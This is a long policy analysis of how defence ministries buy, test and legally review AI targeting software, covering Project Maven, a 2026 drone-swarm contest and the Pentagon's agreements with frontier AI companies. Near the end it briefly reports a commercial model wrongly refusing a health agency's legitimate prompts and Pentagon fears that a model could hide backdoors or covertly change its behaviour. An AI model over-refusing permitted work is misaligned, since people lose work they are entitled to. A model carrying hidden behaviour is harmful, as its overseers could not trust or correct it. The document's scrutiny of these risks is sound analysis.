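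Files also contain little information about the people who will use the software. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) warn that commanders and operators who are supposed to confirm AI-generated targets independently may become too willing to accept them. The ministry can measure this only by having operators use the display, showing them some wrong labels and counting how many they catch. If the software mislabels 2 per cent of civilian vehicles and operators catch half of those mistakes, 1 per cent of the vehicles remain mislabelled. If operators catch nine in ten, 0.2 per cent do. That difference could decide whether a lawyer approves the weapon, even though the software is the same.

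### When an update calls for a new review

Unlike a conventional shell, which is much the same ten years after its review, drone software might change within a month. Allenhöfer argues in the Lieber Institute article that a state must repeat its weapons review once a system's functions and qualities have changed "beyond a certain threshold", and that the new review should consider how the force now uses the system. Neither the article nor Article 36 sets that threshold. A ministry could not keep up with reviewing every update, but if it reviewed none, it would soon be using a version of the weapon that its lawyers had not examined.

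Retraining can make a model better at some tasks and worse at others. Suppose an enemy starts hiding its vehicles under camouflage nets, and the start-up retrains the model to find them. The new version recognises 15 per cent more military vehicles, and its average score rises. But it has also learned to treat draped fabric as a sign of a military vehicle, so it mistakes more tarpaulin-covered farm lorries for military ones. A reviewer who saw only the average score would approve the update despite the added danger to farmers.

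The 2023 directive requires a new senior review for a variant of an approved weapon if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. The Senate bill would also limit each verification to three years. It would treat any "substantially similar variant" of a verified system as verified, but it does not define the phrase, so a programme office in a hurry could apply it to almost any retrained model.

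The contract can settle in advance what counts as a substantial change. For the drone software, the parties might agree on three classes:

- For a repair that leaves the model alone, such as a fix to the display, the start-up gives notice.
- If it retrains the model on the same types of vehicle, it reruns every earlier test and reports the results for each condition. The ministry then runs its own set of images, which the start-up has never seen.
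- If the update adds a type of target or a new environment, replaces the base model, or prepares the software for a different use, the ministry carries out a new weapons review before any unit installs it.

The second class also needs a rule for moving an update into the third. The ministry could require a new review if the error rate for any type of civilian vehicle rose by more than half a percentage point in any condition. The tarpaulin update would need a new review under this rule, even though its average score had improved. The sample must be large enough to detect such a rise, so the same clause should set both the limit and the number of test images.

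If the contract commits the start-up to repeated reviews, as Allenhöfer proposes, the start-up has to supply new records for each one, keep an engineer available for questions, and support the old version until the lawyers have finished reviewing the new one. If it withdrew the old version as soon as it released the new one, the force would have to choose between an unreviewed weapon and no weapon at all.

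The original bid should include the price of this work. The ministry could ask for a fixed fee per review and order as many reviews as it needed. Otherwise, it would have to negotiate each review when the start-up was the only firm that could supply the answers.

### Who carries out the tests

A developer wants its product to pass testing, and the programme office that chose the product usually does too. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states' legal obligations and policy commitments require them to maintain an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. Several governments are trying to do this while buying faster.

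The US Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that somebody outside the weapons programmes would judge whether the weapons worked in realistic conditions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff in May 2025, and the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would have cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate committee's bill would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and targeting AI work as expected against adaptive opponents. With a third of its funding, the office could hardly do that work without relying heavily on tests that others had run.

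Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk of civilian harm. They also doubt whether it always has the data it would need to check proprietary systems. When the government runs fewer tests of its own, it depends more on the developer's test records and has fewer people who could notice gaps in them.

The Senate bill could also affect the independence of testing by creating a command for robotic and autonomous systems. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, reports that the commander would be the main operational test authority for those systems. The Arms Control Association lists training, doctrine and operational employment among the command's other duties. The officer responsible for getting robotic weapons into use would then also judge whether they were ready. People who will depend on a weapon have a strong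 reason to want honest tests, but they also have a reason to accept a flawed weapon if the alternative is having none.

Britain's AI Model Arena, which compares models against defence benchmarks, gives the buyer results that the vendor did not produce. Their independence depends on who chooses the test images and whether vendors can see them, because a developer that knows the benchmark can train for it. An arena also tests a model by itself, so the drone software might score well there but fail once another company had installed it in a drone with a cheap camera and a weak radio link, controlled by a tired operator. A weapons reviewer could use the score to shorten a list of candidates, but would still need tests of the complete weapon.

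In Ukraine, by contrast, little has been published about the review that precedes a listing on the Brave1 market, but products are tested extensively in combat. If Brave1 reviews the products itself, it both promotes and vets them. Combat exposes weak products quickly. Toh and Ayoub recount that autonomous drones sent by American start-ups proved error-prone, hard to repair and easy to foil with fairly basic jamming. Trials with jamming before delivery should have revealed the last fault.

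Combat is nonetheless a poor substitute for testing. A drone that disappears behind enemy lines leaves no record of whether jamming, a software fault or gunfire brought it down, and if it hit the wrong vehicle, nobody may find out. Users' reports are most valuable when they reach the developer's engineers, who can compare them with the training data. A listing agreement could require that the reports reach those engineers and that the seller keep the version that failed.

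### The Senate framework and the compromise bill

The committee's main provision on autonomous weapons, Section 1647 of the Bill Sponsor text, would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law and add to it. It opens by making it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" while providing appropriate human oversight. It would then require the Pentagon, as far as practicable, to ensure that covered systems:

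- let operators supervise them during a mission;
- let commanders or operators intervene or end the use of force;
- allow manual control if an enemy jams or deceives the system;
- give operators enough information about their status and decision logic;
- keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, so that investigators can review an engagement afterwards.

The first three requirements apply only "when appropriate given system design", which leaves designers a good deal of freedom. Two other requirements do not have that qualification: the duty to keep records and, in another subsection, the duty to provide a means to deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. The duty to keep records may be the most useful part of the section for oversight of design, because a developer has to build logging into the software from the start.

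The bill would also set up a central repository of incidents, modelled on aviation's reporting systems. Units would report malfunctions, near misses and cases in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. They would file a report, for example, if an operator noticed at the last moment that the system had mistaken a bus for an armoured vehicle. The section does not require the Pentagon to tell the developer about an incident, or the developer to open its records in response. A contract could add both duties, so that each report led to a search of the training data for the cause.

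The framework covers lethal autonomous weapons and AI that helps validate or acquire targets in lethal engagements, so it could apply to the drone software even if an operator made every decision. But it exempts unarmed platforms and systems "that are not weapon systems". The reconnaissance drone would be exempt, and the start-up might argue that recognition software running on a laptop was too, even when its output guided a strike.

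The bill would broadly codify the existing review process, as the Arms Control Association says, but it would change who conducts the review. The 2023 directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon at each stage. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else chosen by the secretary, would verify it at both stages after consulting the vice chairman. The policy and acquisition chiefs would lose their formal say. The drafters also say that the section is meant to last only until the technology needs less direct oversight, and that it does not prevent rapid deployment in a crisis or war.

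In the autumn, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill. House and Senate negotiators then agreed on a compromise, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text on 8 December. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

The contents list of the compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes several testing provisions under research and evaluation. One concerns deputy directors for the operational test office and the availability of its annual reports. Another keeps the title of a Senate provision on an alternative way to test designated programmes. A third would create a repository of test facilities and regional test hubs.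 In an earlier House version, the House Armed Services Committee explained that the repository would list government, academic and commercial sites where the Pentagon and its partners could test weapons more efficiently. More test sites would help, but they would not replace the staff the test office has lost.

These provisions do not show what happened to the Senate's rules on supervision, shut-off, target-selection records and incident reports. The committee had put those rules in the cyber and AI part of its bill, so their absence from the research part does not show that the negotiators dropped them. Because the rules may not have survived, an official signing an AI agreement in December 2026 should treat them as proposals and write any that the programme needs into the agreement, starting with the target-selection logs.

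## When a system bought for another purpose becomes part of a weapon

Lawyers and testers can review a weapon only if somebody tells them it exists. In the drone case, the ministry bought software for a camera drone, which could end up in a weapon without anyone formally deciding to buy one. Engineers might retrain the software, another company might build it into a product, or the ministry might order more copies for a different aircraft. Each of these is a change of use if the software then helps to choose or hit targets.

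### Three routes from a camera to a weapon

Retraining is the hardest change to notice. Suppose the ministry wants the software to rank vehicles by their value as targets instead of labelling them. The start-up can guess the purpose from the new categories if it does the retraining, but it may never find out if the ministry's own engineers do it under a licence to retrain. The results still appear on an analyst's screen, so it may not occur to anyone to consult a weapons lawyer. A cautious state could review the ranking tool under Article 36 as a means or method of warfare, but it might also decide that the tool falls outside the treaty.

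The ranking also calls for different evidence. Anyone can check from a photograph whether a vehicle is a lorry, but whether it is worth attacking depends on who is using it and why. The model learns the ranking from the judgements of the people who labelled the images, so reviewers need to see the instructions those people followed. If the start-up did the retraining, the sample access clause covers these instructions. If the ministry did it, the instructions should be in its own files, and the clause still gives the ministry access to the start-up's records of the original model. Under ordinary commercial terms, it would probably have no right to those records.

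Alternatively, a drone maker might license the software and connect it to the steering of an explosive drone, which then flies towards whatever the software labels an armoured vehicle. The start-up may know only that it sold a licence. The ministry knows that it is buying a weapon, so a weapons review is more likely here than after retraining, but the drone maker may not have the training records. The older reconnaissance contract may not help either, because it covers the version that the start-up delivered to the ministry, and the drone maker may have a later one. To prevent this, that contract could define the software as every version derived from the same model, whoever supplies it.

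The third route is follow-on production. If the Pentagon had funded the reconnaissance software as a prototype OT, it could order production without a new competition and add an armed drone to the list of aircraft. The programme office would know about the drone, but the start-up might see only an order for 500 more licences. Lawyers could disagree about whether the armed drone was an expanded use of the prototype or a separate project that needed its own competition. A legal review should still take place before fielding, but by then changing the design would be expensive. The Pentagon's access to the records depends on whether the prototype's access clause is still in force, so the OT should extend that clause to any follow-on production award.

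### What weapons policy leaves out

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, but not unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It therefore excludes a camera drone, and probably a decision-support tool that only suggests targets on an analyst's screen. If engineers build the same tool into a weapon's controls, the weapon is at least semi-autonomous and the directive applies. The directive clearly covers a launcher with the software built in, but not a laptop whose user radios the coordinates to an artillery battery, although both arrangements could lead to the same mistaken strike.

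The directive also exempts early science and technology work, including laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz explained in a Breaking Defense report (2023). Even the most advanced programmes, among them the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still at that stage. The exemption is reasonable because reviewing ideas that engineers may soon abandon would waste officials' time. But engineers often choose training data and architecture during this period, and a prototype OT can pay for realistic trials before the first senior review, which is due when a programme reaches formal development.

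In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Every programme may have been exempt or still experimental, so this does not prove that anyone evaded the policy. But it does mean that a ministry cannot rely on a policy review to prompt its first request for design records. A contract can require those records from the first day of research, even for systems the weapons policy does not cover.

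### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is the best-known case of image-recognition software that became part of military targeting. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in April 2017. Its first phase was meant to automatically identify cars, buildings and people in drone video, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018). The journalist Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the Pentagon also wanted Google to build a map display, a sort of Google Earth for war.

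The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes emails in which Google's sales team explained that the company was working for the Pentagon through a partner, ECS Federal, which held the contract. Google was to receive $15 million over 18 months, and the team expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. The terms also prevented press releases about Google's role unless both sides agreed.

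When the work became public in March 2018, a Google spokesperson said the technology flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not operate or fly drones or launch weapons. More than 3,100 employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build warfare technology, according to The New York Times. In the letter, which Trope quotes, the employees accepted that Greene had ruled out a few direct uses, but pointed out that after delivery the technology "could easily be used to assist in these tasks".

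Greene's assurance also did not cover targeting, since software can help choose a target without flying a drone or firing anything. The Pentagon had already announced that analysts were using Maven for strikes against ISIS. Google's software was probably not involved, because the company's internal timeline put the start of Air Force analysts' tests in June 2018. But according to the same timeline, Google was considering "more challenging use-cases" for its customer.

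Manson later concluded that the Pentagon had intended to use Maven for targeting from early on. In an interview with The Verge that appears in techyes' *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, Manson quotes one person as saying, "The goal of the intel is to take out high-value targets." If Manson is right, the Pentagon's purpose hardly changed, and Google's public description of the work was too narrow. A clause requiring notice of a change in purpose would not have helped, because the Pentagon could have said that nothing had changed. The original contract therefore needs to state whether the software's output may support strikes.

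At a staff meeting in April 2018, Greene apologised for signing the contract without ethical guidelines and promised to take on no similar work until Google had some (Fortune, 2018). On 1 June, she announced that Google would continue the work until March 2019 but not renew the contract (The Intercept, 2018). Trope argues that Google probably could not have stopped sooner, because federal contractors generally have to keep working during a dispute. But Trope treats Google as the main contractor, when it was a subcontractor and would have had that duty only if its agreement with ECS included it.

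The programme continued without Google. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services took over more of the work on algorithms and computing, and Palantir built the display, which became the Maven Smart System. During the war in Ukraine, American forces used it to find Russian tanks. The algorithms had been trained on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan and could not recognise tanks in snow, so the forces sent new satellite images to the United States so that the algorithms could be retrained quickly. The forces passed the tanks' locations to Ukraine, up to 267 in one day. They called these locations "points of interest" because a "target" had to go through a formal process, and because the United States wanted to avoid becoming a direct participant in the war. A contract clause that applied only to "targets" might not have covered them.

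The Army's 18th Airborne Corps also gradually reduced the human role. According to Manson, people originally handled six key steps, from assessing the data to reporting the result of a strike. With Maven, they handled only two, deciding to act and carrying out the action. A change like this can happen without being tied to any single update.

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, which gives it its own long-term funding. Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026) describes Maven as software that identifies targets and as the US military's main AI operating system. It reports that the military had struck thousands of targets in Iran in three weeks. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026)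 quotes a former senior defence official who worried that the military could start targeting directly from the platform, instead of giving suggested targets to people for review. The Pentagon might be able to do that without buying anything new. Outsiders would have trouble finding out because, according to Lawfare, the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since soon after the Google dispute.

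### The 2026 drone-swarm challenge

Companies in a more recent Pentagon project had clearer warning that they might be helping to build a weapon. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in awards for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's speech, typing or touch input into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), an official said the orchestrator would directly affect the "lethality" of these systems.

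The contest has five phases, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. It starts with software alone and then moves to real vehicles. Later phases call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". A company could therefore supply a component that looks harmless in the first phase but becomes part of a weapon by the last.

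Suppliers chose very different roles in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) describes a narrow role for OpenAI, while The Decoder reports that xAI works on the whole project. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* reports that Google was selected but withdrew on 11 February. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources and on records that Bloomberg reviewed, and they describe proposals, not signed agreements.

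| Company | What it offered | Reported limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as a partner in two bids | Turning spoken commands into digital instructions | No swarm operation, weapons integration or targeting authority | Both bids selected |
| SpaceX and xAI | Work on the whole project | None reported | Selected |
| Anthropic | Turning a commander's intent into instructions and coordinating the fleet | No autonomous targeting or weapons decisions | Not selected |
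| Google | Not reported | Not reported | Selected, then withdrew |

Google officially cited a lack of resources, but the records that Bloomberg saw mention an internal ethics review. Anthropic thought its proposal was consistent with its refusal to support fully autonomous weapons because a person could still monitor and stop the swarm.

The limits on OpenAI's role describe what its component does but do not address what can go wrong if it fails. Suppose a commander says "follow the second truck but do not engage", and the software drops the last four words. The drones might then attack the truck, even though the software has no targeting authority. Reviewers would need to know how often the software drops a "not", and whether the developer tested it with gunfire in the background or with speakers under stress.

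The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement does not mention design records, although the detailed rules might. Companies had only 12 days to apply, and none could join after the first round. Those that performed well were to move straight to follow-on contracts. The Pentagon's best chance to demand records from every competitor was therefore in the entry rules. The contest was supposed to take six months, but it was apparently still running on 19 November. That day, the Pentagon announced progress and promised to publish the results when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

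### Terms that could close the gap

The government often knows about a new use when the developer does not. In a 2026 letter, Google employees argued that their company cannot monitor how its AI is used on classified networks that are cut off from outside systems, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The duty to give notice should therefore fall mainly on the ministry. The official who proposes the new use would tell the office that manages the original contract, which would ask the developer for the records. Integrators should also have to notify the ministry, because they may be the first to plan on connecting the system to a weapon.

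The notice can be short. If the weapon is secret, the ministry could say only that it needs the records for a weapons review. The notice also doesn't have to give the developer a veto, which matters in the United States because the June 2026 memorandum opposes company control over military systems. A clause that only gives the government more information would not restrict what the government may do.

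The start-up has to keep records from the award of the contract, but the ministry could pay for record-keeping and access separately. Suppose the start-up charges $30,000 a year to keep complete records and $200,000 to open them for a weapons review, with engineers available to answer questions. Over five years, the ministry would pay $150,000 if it never armed the drone and $350,000 if it did. Suppose that without the records it would have to spend $1 million on extra tests before arming the drone. Paying for the records would then save money on average if the chance of arming the drone is more than about 19 per cent. The ministry should get the $200,000 price in writing before award, when it has the most leverage.

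If the start-up licenses its software to a drone maker, the flow-down clause in that licence should let the ministry inspect the start-up's records without going through the drone maker.

To ensure that a new weapons review takes place before anyone connects the software to a weapon, the ministry could withhold the integrator's payment for that work until the review is finished. In an emergency, a senior official could allow temporary use in the conditions already tested and set a deadline for completing the review.

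### Whether the duty would cover all software

Almost any general-purpose software could help a military use a weapon. Soldiers type attack orders in word processors, store target lists in spreadsheets and send both over ordinary networks. If every supplier had to keep years of design records because its product might support a strike, the ministry would pay for records that nobody read, and some companies would stop selling to it.

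This is a good argument against a duty based on what software could do. A narrower duty could depend on what the ministry connects the software to. It would require a full inspection only when the software's output helps to select, rank or track a target, or can aim, release or stop a weapon.

| Software and use | Full inspection? |
|---|---|
| Word processor used to type an attack order | No, because the author decides what it says |
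| Language model that summarises news for a daily briefing | No |
| The same model when it drafts a list of proposed targets | Yes |
| Vehicle recognition on the camera drone | Not yet |
| Speech software that passes attack orders to armed drones | Yes |
| Map database used to check what stands at a target's location | Yes, but of the data only |

The map database is the hardest case. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which was in the wrong place on a map that nobody had updated. In 2026, on the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike killed more than 150 people at a girls' school that had once been part of a naval base. The historian Kevin Baker, whom techyes quotes, blamed people who had not updated a database, and also blamed a targeting system fast enough to make the error lethal. A contract trigger that excluded databases would miss errors like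 these. Inspectors would need the source of each entry and the date when someone last checked it, but not the database company's source code.

A narrow trigger can also take effect too late, because the ministry may connect the software to a weapon years after the developer made its main design choices. The ministry can deal with this by requiring more suppliers to keep records than to undergo inspection. Any supplier whose product has a potential weapons use, as the start-up's does, would keep records from the start, but would open them fully for a weapons review only if the ministry connected the product to a weapon. For software with a 1 per cent chance of ending up in a weapon, even the record keeping in the example would cost far more than it was likely to save.

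The trigger also has to cover gradual changes like those in Maven. A contract could require a new inspection whenever the ministry removes a human check between the software's output and a strike, even if the software stays the same. The ministry should name an official to decide borderline cases and record the reasons. That official should not work for the programme office that wants the new use.

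## The Pentagon's agreements with frontier AI companies

The Pentagon had a chance to negotiate terms like these in July 2025, when it made agreements with four frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced general-purpose models. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The agreements were prototype OTs, so the two sides could agree on any level of access to the design.

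Outsiders knew little about the terms until September 2026, when reporters obtained more than 400 pages through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government had heavily redacted many of the pages, but The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes enough of the rest to show roughly what oversight the Pentagon obtained.

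The $200 million figure is a ceiling. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards, lists a potential value of $1,999,999 for OpenAI's agreement. If the Pentagon had committed only that much, OpenAI still had to win nearly all of the $200 million, and officials could have asked for design records before ordering more.

### What the companies agreed to share

All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision that works in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies agreed to:

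- comment on the Pentagon's AI strategies;
- brief officials on how well their models perform, how people use them and where the technology is heading;
- forecast the risks of models they have yet to release;
- send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined situation.

These terms give the Pentagon some influence over design, because its data and problems help decide what the engineers work on. But the unredacted text gives it no right to inspect the design. If the start-up in the drone case had signed the same terms, it would have to brief the ministry on its software's performance, but none of the published provisions would oblige it to hand over test logs, list its image sources or let an inspector question its engineers. The company would choose what went into the briefing. It could also train on any test datasets it received, so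 the ministry would need to keep some test data back.

Later amendments added deliverables, but the government withheld their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Some of those deliverables could be test logs or data sheets, so any conclusion drawn from the redacted text is provisional.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, distrusts the arrangement. AI companies' risk forecasts have so far included little evidence, Khlaaf told The Intercept, and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human survival. Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest in companies reporting on the dangers of their own products and would rely on independent assessment instead.

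The criticism applies most clearly to the performance briefings, since a company hoping for a bigger award has an incentive to emphasise its best results. It is a weaker argument for doing without the forecasts. Few people outside a company know much about its next model, so the Pentagon should ask the company about it. An independent assessor would need much of the same information from the company, along with a right to check it, which the published terms do not provide.

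It is also unclear what the Pentagon checked before making the awards. DefenseScoop asked the AI office whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models, and did not get a full answer. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, Khlaaf points out that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than these awards did.

### How the Pentagon tested Claude

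The Pentagon tested at least one company's models itself. Anthropic later sued the Pentagon, and Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Before each new version of Claude goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test its security and evaluate it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work, and only responds to feedback and requests.

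These tests are more useful than a briefing because the company doesn't choose the questions. But they cover only the model's behaviour, not how Anthropic trained it. The Pentagon later complained about this in a memo of 2 March 2026, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael described Claude as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government then conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model, which would mean the Pentagon has the same problem with the models it uses instead.

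According to Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and to update it the company has to train a new model and replace the old one. This would make inspections easier to schedule, because an access clause could require a new set of design records with each replacement.

### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic's two refusals

In 2025, companies could still limit what the Pentagon did with their models. When OpenAI announced its pilot programme with the Pentagon, it said that all uses had to be consistent with OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

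Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its models were only written terms. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike on the girls' school in Iran when Bloomberg News asked.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording, "any lawful use". Under such a term, the limits are set by law rather than by the vendor, and the Pentagon is the first to decide what the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the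 two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two refusals. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Test results could support or undermine the reliability argument, which is mainly about the model, but they cannot settle the surveillance argument because it is largely about gaps in the law.

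On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused two days later. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even outside their defence work.

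### OpenAI's terms and safeguards

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on the same day. The company published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Any use in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must first undergo rigorous testing under Directive 3000.09. After public criticism, the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans on 2 March.

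| | Anthropic's military terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Basis of the limits | The company's usage policy | Mostly laws and policies that the government interprets |
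| Technical enforcement | None after deployment | Safeguards that the company runs in the cloud |
| What the company can see | Not the Pentagon's prompts | Enough, according to OpenAI, to verify that its limits hold |

OpenAI sums up its position on weapons as "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. The published clause is narrower, because it applies only where another rule requires human control. If the Pentagon approved an autonomous weapon under the 2023 directive, the clause might not prevent OpenAI's model from directing it.

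OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards. It runs the model in the cloud with what it calls a safety stack, which includes programs called classifiers that can detect forbidden uses. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers also work with the government. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not cover.

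That is a reasonable point about a drone that may lose its radio link, since it might not be able to reach a model in the cloud. But a cloud model can still suggest targets to an analyst, and Claude may already have done so. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven system. Neither company's limits clearly forbid this if people make the final decisions. The Pentagon therefore needs design evidence for uses that the developers already permit.

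The embedded engineers could help provide it. An amendment dated 27 February allows OpenAI to place staff with combatant commands and in theatres of war. An engineer on site could explain a strange answer from the system much faster than a written report could. But the engineers' stated job is to help the government install and use the system, and the published terms do not oblige them to discuss training choices or failed tests. A tester who depends on an engineer's goodwill may not get answers to awkward questions.

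### What the redactions hide

The 27 February amendment also contains a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted entirely. It might describe how the Pentagon checks the model, how OpenAI monitors the Pentagon's use of it, or both. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may include one.

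Another passage became public, by mistake according to the Pentagon and OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of OpenAI's agreement labelled P00003. Its deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The agreement defines these as models built for national security that have "minimal refusal rates".

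OpenAI says that it rejected this wording when the Pentagon proposed it and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. But the reporters had asked only for final documents, and none they received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that the document was not final. A separate document shows that both sides signed some version of P00003 on 6 February.

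The denials are specific enough to be plausible, and nobody has produced a signed page containing the phrase. OpenAI's account also implies that the Pentagon did ask for such a model. The later agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all its text, so outsiders cannot check what replaced the disputed wording.

A request for fewer refusals is legitimate, but a refusal rate by itself is a poor specification. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A military analyst has even more reason to ask about weapons and disease.

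Suppose a model refuses 50 of 1,000 requests, 40 of them wrongly and 10 rightly. The developer retrains it, and it now refuses only 10. If these are the 10 it should refuse, the retraining worked perfectly. If the retraining cut both kinds of refusal in the same proportion, the model still wrongly refuses 8 requests and now carries out 8 that it should refuse. The refusal rate is 1 per cent in both cases, so a buyer that asks for fewer refusals should also ask for the test prompts and the model's answers before and after retraining.

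### The supply chain designation in court

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The courts reached opposite results. One law, section 3252 of title 10, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems when an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

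In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its powers under section 3252. The government's entire justification was Michael's four-page memo, which he wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

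The ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a customer may reject a vendor's terms, but the government may not use powers outside the deal to punish the vendor for refusing.

Before the Pentagon excludes a supplier under section 3252, it must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found that nothing in the record shows which measures it considered. The government told the court it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude's behaviour in advance to reflect the company's moral and policy views. An obvious less intrusive measure would have been to seek more evidence about Claude's design by asking for the training instructions, the history of changes and a right to question the engineers. This evidence could not have proved that the model had no hidden behaviour,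 but it would have made such behaviour harder to conceal. Switching suppliers doesn't remove the risk, because the new supplier also trains its models out of the Pentagon's sight.

In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war, and it thought the likely harm was mainly financial and limited to one company. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon's restrictions on its own use of Claude, and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, therefore remained in force despite Lin's ruling.

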